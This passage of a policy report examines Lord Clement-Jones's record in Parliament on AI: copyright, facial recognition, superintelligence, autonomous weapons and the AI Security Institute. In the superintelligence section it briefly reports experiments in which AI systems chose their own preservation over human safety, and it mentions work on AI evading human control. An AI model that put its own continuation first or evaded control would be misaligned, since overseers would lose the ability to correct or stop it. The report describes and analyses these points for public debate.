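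In June 2026 he told the Lords that there were already 274 commercial licensing agreements between content providers and AI developers, so the idea that legal licensing was impossible "has always been false". The number comes from a report by the consultancy WPI Economics, commissioned by the BPI, the record industry's trade body. The report covers a range of creative sectors, not only music, according to Music Week's *BPI report*. Not all 274 agreements are licences to train AI. Most involve generative AI, but some are about identifying content or managing rights, according to Interspace Music's *BPI Report Counts 274 AI Licensing Deals Across Creative Industries*.

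The figure shows that licensing is possible, which was his point. It doesn't show how much AI training material the deals cover, or whether small creators can get such deals. A survey of 31 independent music companies in the same report found that 5% of the smaller ones had completed a deal, which is probably one company.

He also complained that ministers had sidelined even a requirement that web crawlers, the programs that collect material from websites, identify themselves. This would demand much less than full disclosure, but publishers would at least know who was taking their articles.

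A disclosure duty remains possible. The government said in August 2026, in reply to Edward Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights*, that it was still considering what role transparency should play, including a legal duty. By October it was unclear which minister was in charge, so Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture committee, asked in the House of Commons letter *AI and copyright* (2026).

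The courts may settle part of the dispute first. The picture agency Getty Images failed in the High Court to hold the developer Stability AI liable for infringing its copyright, and took the case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026. The ruling will probably leave some copyright questions open, as the law firm Pinsent Masons argues in *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

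### Live facial recognition

Police use live facial recognition to scan the faces of people passing a camera and compare them with a watchlist. Clement-Jones objects that no Act of Parliament specifically authorises this or sets its limits. In January 2026 he told the Lords that the government's Crime and Policing Bill might be the place to deal with it, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026).

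Clement-Jones proposed an amendment that would have restricted police use of facial recognition. The Conservative front bench opposed it, arguing that data protection law and other safeguards already applied, and that waiting for both Houses to approve a new code could delay the technology where police most needed it, according to Parallel Parliament. The Home Office says that facial recognition helps police catch thousands of dangerous criminals every year.

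One supporter told peers that the Court of Appeal had found police use of facial recognition legal (Parallel Parliament). This is misleading, because in 2020 the court found that South Wales Police had used the technology unlawfully, though it did not rule out the technology itself. The rules left officers too much discretion over who to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras, and the force had not done enough to check the software for racial or sex bias.

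Lord Pannick, a leading barrister, saw live facial recognition as a vital tool. But according to Parallel Parliament, he told the Lords in March that human rights law requires any interference with privacy to be "in accordance with the law", as well as necessary and proportionate. This means that the rules must be clear enough for people to know roughly when the police can use the technology. This is the best argument for Clement-Jones's position, because it applies even if the technology works well.

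The Liberal Democrats tried to add limits on facial recognition to the bill that month. Westminster Brief reports that Baroness Doocey proposed banning live facial recognition at protests where police had imposed conditions, until Parliament approved a code of practice. Another of her amendments would have stopped police from running facial recognition searches on driving licence data. It lost by 40 votes to 123, according to UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026). Lord Young of Acton, who later spoke against a cross-sector AI regulator, was the only Conservative to vote for it. The bill became law on 29 April, according to Parallel Parliament, without the restrictions Clement-Jones wanted.

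Ministers have since moved closer to his position. They maintain that police already have a legal basis for using facial recognition, but in December 2025 they began consulting on a specific legal framework with clearer rules, according to Westminster Brief's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2025). On 4 November 2026 the Home Office promised new safeguards and an independent watchdog in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The government plans to include them in a Police Reform Bill for England and Wales, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). For now, police rely on their general powers and on data protection, equality and human rights law.

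### Work, deepfakes, health data and competition

Clement-Jones has done less on AI at work. When Knight asked why his bill covered only public authorities, he answered that a government with reservations about a limited bill would have even more about a broad one. But he was "very sympathetic" to making employers assess the impact of algorithms on their workers, an idea from the Institute for the Future of Work. Such assessments would help because the new data protection safeguards rely largely on the individual worker, who may not know that software has marked them down. The idea remains a proposal, and in September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights was still reporting that AI had flagged workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause.

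Baroness Owen, a Conservative peer, took the lead on deepfakes. The Lords considered her private member's bill on sexually explicit images on the day it passed Clement-Jones's bill. He noted that both subjects had also come up in the data bill. Owen had more success with the data bill than he did, because the 2025 Act made it a crime to create an intimate deepfake of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. People still have no general right to control digital copies of their face or voice. The government had planned to consult on this in summer 2026, and Dinenage was asking in October when the consultation would start.

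The Online Safety Act, as Parliament passed it in 2023, mainly regulated search engines and services where users share material, so a chatbot that offered neither search nor sharing could fall outside it. Clement-Jones's own bill would have covered a chatbot only if a public authority used it to help make a decision about a person.

He used health data mainly as a warning. At second reading he said 3.3 million people had opted out of sharing their NHS data, and that public trust could collapse in the same way if ministers were careless about automated decisions. His bill, which lapsed, would have covered administrative decisions by NHS bodies but contained no new rules on sharing patients' records.

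Clement-Jones complains that the government applies competition law too slowly. A 2024 Act lets the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) set binding rules of conduct for the most powerful technology firms. In June 2026 he said that the CMA had done so for Google, but that Amazon's cloud business remained unregulated after years of investigation. He also warned that the government's planned competition reform bill threatened the CMA's independence.

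Lord Black, who chairs the News Media Association and so speaks for an industry with a stake in the Google rules, told the same debate that they had already had an effect. He said Google had just announced it would give publishers around the world more control over how it used their work. Competition law had given publishers some of the control that peers had failed to win for them through the data bill.

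## How does he weigh superintelligence and AI weapons against present harms?

In 2018 Clement-Jones's committee discussed superintelligent machines and decided that ordinary dangers mattered more. By January 2026 he was warning the Lords that people could lose control of superintelligence, and was backing international limits on its development.

### From Bletchley to 2026

In 2023 the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, began to warn that AI could threaten human existence, and called an international summit on AI safety, to be held at Bletchley Park that November. Clement-Jones mostly used Sunak's warnings to criticise the government's own white paper. According to Parallel Parliament, in June he asked the minister, Viscount Camrose, how the warnings could fit with a voluntary approach, and whether a "screeching U-turn" was coming. Camrose defended the white paper as adaptable.

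In July Clement-Jones complained that Sunak seemed to "oscillate between various narratives" (Parallel Parliament (2023)). Most of the risks he raised in his own speech already existed, such as bias, misuse of personal data, misinformation and deepfakes. He called public trust the most pressing challenge. But he also asked whether Camrose agreed that the country needed to regulate before artificial general intelligence arrived.

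The week before the summit, he quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that sandwich shops face more regulations than AI companies. He wanted "clear, effective and proportionate regulation", but didn't ask for limits on how capable AI could become. Camrose replied that it was too early to regulate AI because nobody yet understood it well enough, according to Parallel Parliament.

His book, published in March 2024, was largely about ordinary uses of AI. When he spoke that April about destruction on a mass scale, he meant autonomous weapons.

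On 8 January 2026 he put much more weight on losing control of AI. He told peers that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, had reported experiments in which AI systems chose their own preservation over human safety. He also cited Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, who doubts that traditional ways of containing a technology will work on AI. But in the same speech he asked for a broader definition of safety, covering financial, societal, reputational and mental health risks as well as physical harm (Parallel Parliament). He also pressed ministers on skills and on AI's energy use.

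He added superintelligence to his older concerns without dropping them, and that month he was also trying to restrict live facial recognition. But he did not say which problem should come first if ministers had time for only one bill.

### The argument of January 2026

He made his fullest case on 29 January, in a debate that the Labour peer Lord Hunt of Kings Heath had called on an international moratorium. According to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), he argued that:

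1. The major AI companies are openly trying to build superintelligence, and many experts think they could succeed within five to ten years.
2. Nobody has a method for containing or controlling a system smarter than humans.
3. Rules on how people use AI will fail once a system is more intelligent than its regulator.
4. Governments therefore need to limit the development of superintelligence, through an international agreement.

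Experts disagree about the timing. Lord Tarassenko told the same debate that general AI was still at the lowest of five levels on Google DeepMind's scale, which has superintelligence at the top (Parallel Parliament, 2026). But he expected the next generation of models to move up a level. Clement-Jones's argument works whatever the exact date, as long as there is a serious chance that superintelligence will arrive before governments are ready for it.

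On control, he cited Bengio's warnings and an admission by Anthropic's chief executive that people understand only 3% of how current systems work. The self-preservation experiments are worrying, but researchers could still switch the systems off, so the experiments do not show that a more capable system would be impossible to control. He claimed only that no method of controlling one exists today. The government seems to take the problem seriously, since the AISI's alignment project is distributing up to £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI controllable.

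His point about regulators, as he put it, is too simple. Financial regulators can supervise banks full of very clever people because they can fine a bank or bar its staff from working. Rules on use work only if a user controls the system and a regulator can punish that user. If nobody controls the system, a fine comes too late. So this part of the argument depends on the claim about control. It is a good reason to regulate the developers of superintelligence, but not to stop regulating a recruitment program through the employer that uses it.

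The case for an international agreement is partly practical. Lord Leong had told him on 8 January that American companies provided most of the leading models. A British law could restrict what those companies sold in Britain, but could not stop them from building superintelligence in the United States.

### Red lines and the ozone layer

Clement-Jones told the Lords that he had joined the Global Call for AI Red Lines because of the control problem. More than 300 prominent people launched this appeal during the UN General Assembly in September 2025. He said they wanted to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus on how to do it safely.

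The appeal's text does not include that prohibition. Its signatories urge governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. According to the Global Call for AI Red Lines, the organisers give examples of possible red lines, such as a ban on systems that can copy or greatly improve themselves without human permission, but do not endorse any specific ones.

He seems to have merged the Red Lines appeal with the Statement on Superintelligence, which came out a month later. According to the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group behind it, that statement calls for a prohibition on building superintelligence, "not lifted before there is broad scientific consensus" on safety and control, and strong public buy-in. His wording is almost the same. The mistake matters because the signatories of the Red Lines appeal include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki,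 and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton. By signing it they did not agree to stop their companies from building superintelligence.

He also described the proposals of ControlAI, a campaign group that he said had the support of more than 100 British parliamentarians. It wants to ban the deliberate development of superintelligence and license other advanced AI, requiring developers to show that a system is safe before they deploy it. These proposals are closer to a workable law than the Red Lines appeal, though he did not explain how inspectors would tell that a company was deliberately building superintelligence.

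He cited the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, as evidence that countries can agree quickly. He said every country had signed it within two years, which is wrong. Algeria joined in 1992, Albania in 1999 and Afghanistan in 2004, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that deplete the Ozone Layer*. The last country did not ratify the treaty until September 2009, according to the United Nations' *Treaties and Decisions*.

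The true history still gives him some support, because the protocol came into force in January 1989 without waiting for every country. An agreement on superintelligence might likewise start with the few countries able to build it. But chemicals that damage the ozone layer offered no great military advantage, whereas superintelligence might. Lord Hunt's example of the Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer comparison, because countries agreed under it to give up weapons and created an international body to check that they had.

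### Would rivals comply?

Several peers who shared his fears did not think a moratorium would work. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, thought it highly desirable but impossible in the short term, because the United States would not regulate AI while Donald Trump was president. Tarassenko thought it could not be enforced.

Lord Markham worried more about North Korea or al-Qaeda getting superintelligence first. He said nuclear weapons have spread even though they need huge facilities that other countries can observe. He thought superintelligence would take fewer resources and be easier to hide. He preferred heavy spending on checking models and on "kill switches", which Britain could then offer to the world.

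His objection is strong against a moratorium that only Western countries obey, but Hunt had asked for an international one. He also probably overstates how easy frontier AI is to build. Lord Knight told the Lords in November 2024 that it needs massive computing power and a lot of energy and money, according to Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024). A terrorist group would struggle to get these unnoticed, though it might steal a finished model. The harder problem is a powerful state that refuses to join, or joins and cheats. Clement-Jones admitted that the United States had rejected moratoria, and he did not say how to change its position.

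Baroness Lloyd replied for the government without saying whether it would seek a moratorium. She said that nobody could be sure how AI would develop, and that ministers would rely on evidence, technical research and cooperation with other countries. She also argued that Britain would be safest if it was competitive in AI, because it matters who builds the models.

Three days earlier, Clement-Jones had asked her how the government could claim to take superintelligence seriously when it had not even published a consultation. She answered that existing regulators already covered "most AI systems", and that she would not speculate about future legislation (Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI Debate*). She did not rule out new rules for the rest, but she proposed none. On 3 February Leong said only that the government would legislate "where necessary" (Parallel Parliament's *AI Superintelligence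 Debate*, 2026). Neither minister explained what the government would do if it learned that a company was about to build a system nobody could control.

### The AI Security Institute

The AISI is the body most likely to discover this, but Clement-Jones complains that it has "advisory powers only". It tests models under voluntary agreements with the companies that make them, so a company can refuse.

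In November 2024 Lord Vallance promised to put the AISI on a statutory footing, as part of the AI bill that Labour never introduced. But in the same speech, when asked about mandatory safety tests, he called the voluntary approach "the correct one". He said that companies wanted to come to the AISI, and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had given it access to models before and after release. So the bill might have given the AISI a basis in law without requiring companies to give it access to their models.

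By January 2026 the institute had tested more than 30 models. Lloyd said that companies had used its findings to strengthen their safeguards, and that close collaboration was the best way to proceed. This is a good record, and a company that cooperates willingly may share more than the law could compel. But it is little evidence that collaboration would work with a company that prefers not to cooperate, or with one that releases a model despite a worrying test result.

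Tarassenko wanted the government to consult on the pros and cons of making the AISI statutory and compelling companies to open their models for safety testing. Compulsory testing is much more achievable than a worldwide moratorium, because Britain could require it for any model sold there. Some companies might then keep their best models out of the country. The institute would need a further power to block a model that failed.

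Clement-Jones also objects to the body's name. Ministers founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and changed "Safety" to "Security" in 2025. On 8 January he called the change inexplicable and said it muddled two distinct concepts. Security usually means protection from hostile people, such as hackers, while safety also covers accidents and systems that behave in unintended ways.

The institute seems to have continued its work on the risk of losing control of AI under its new name. Lloyd said one of its priorities was to track abilities that could help AI evade human control. The new name fits less well with the financial and mental health risks that Clement-Jones wants to count as safety issues.

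But his September 2026 conference amendment proposed a remit for the AISI that covered dangerous frontier systems and not ethical considerations. This is consistent with his broader definition of safety only if another body, such as the single regulator his party had proposed, deals with everyday harms.

### Autonomous weapons

He has worried about AI weapons for much longer than about superintelligence. Under the fifth principle of his committee's 2018 code, AI should never hold autonomous power to hurt people. According to Hansard, he told the Lords in May 2022 that both the 2018 report and the 2020 follow-up had criticised the lack of a definition of autonomous weapons. Ministers had since told the peers that NATO had agreed what "autonomous" and "automated" meant, but there was still no comprehensive definition of a lethal autonomous weapon.

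Lord Parkinson, the minister, replied that countries had not agreed on one. He said Britain was trying to build norms through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty under which governments negotiate limits on particular weapons. Clement-Jones complained that Britain opposed legal limits on autonomous weapons in those talks.

The Lords set up a committee on AI in weapon systems in January 2023 at Clement-Jones's suggestion, according to *Proceed with caution* (2023) by Drone Wars UK, which campaigns for international controls on these weapons. The committee's transcript, *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems* (2023), shows that Lord Lisvane was the chair and Clement-Jones a member.

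The committee heard 35 witnesses and reported that December. It did not oppose all autonomous weapons. Some witnesses had argued that such weapons could be more accurate than existing ones and reduce casualties, and the committee thought the net effect was difficult to determine. It wanted humans to keep control at every stage, from design to deployment. It also called for a ban on AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons, and for a swift international agreement to prohibit systems that could not comply with international humanitarian law, which governs how wars are fought.

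When the Lords debated the report in April 2024, Clement-Jones said the committee had shown that a working definition of autonomous weapons was possible if it distinguished fully from partially autonomous systems. The government still resisted adopting one, saying that existing humanitarian law was enough as long as a human was involved in deploying weapons, and that British forces did not use systems that deploy lethal force without human involvement. Clement-Jones welcomed that commitment, but said the lack of a definition let the government assert that it neither had nor intended to develop fully autonomous weapons (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024)).

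He was right that the assertion is hard to check, because "human involvement" could mean that an officer examines every target or only launches a drone and lets it select the targets. He mentioned Lavender, an Israeli system that identified people as possible targets in Gaza. Officers approved the targets, so a ban on weapons that kill without any human involvement would not have covered it.

He asked whether ministers would support a call by the UN Secretary-General and the International Committee of the Red Cross for states to negotiate a binding treaty by 2026. Britain had backed a UN resolution on autonomous weapons the previous November, but the resolution only began consultations. A treaty would be open to cheating, because a drone that a person steers and one that picks its own targets may differ only in software. In January 2026 he told the Lords that he was "increasingly alarmed"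 about AI, "particularly in the field of defence".

### The Council of Europe convention

Britain has already signed one binding treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Countries that ratify the convention must make sure that public bodies' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also address the risks from private companies, with some choice about how. They must assess and reduce risks, give people a way to seek redress, and consider whether to ban or suspend uses of AI that are incompatible with human rights.

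The convention would support much of what Clement-Jones wants on present harms, such as impact assessments for public bodies. It would do less about his newer fears. It does not prohibit superintelligence, and it would not limit autonomous weapons because it does not cover national defence.

These duties apply only to countries that ratify the convention, so signing it did not bind Britain to them. In November 2024 Vallance cited the signature as evidence that the government took people's rights seriously. In January 2026 Lloyd told Clement-Jones and the other peers that Britain had helped to shape the convention, but she gave no date for ratifying it.
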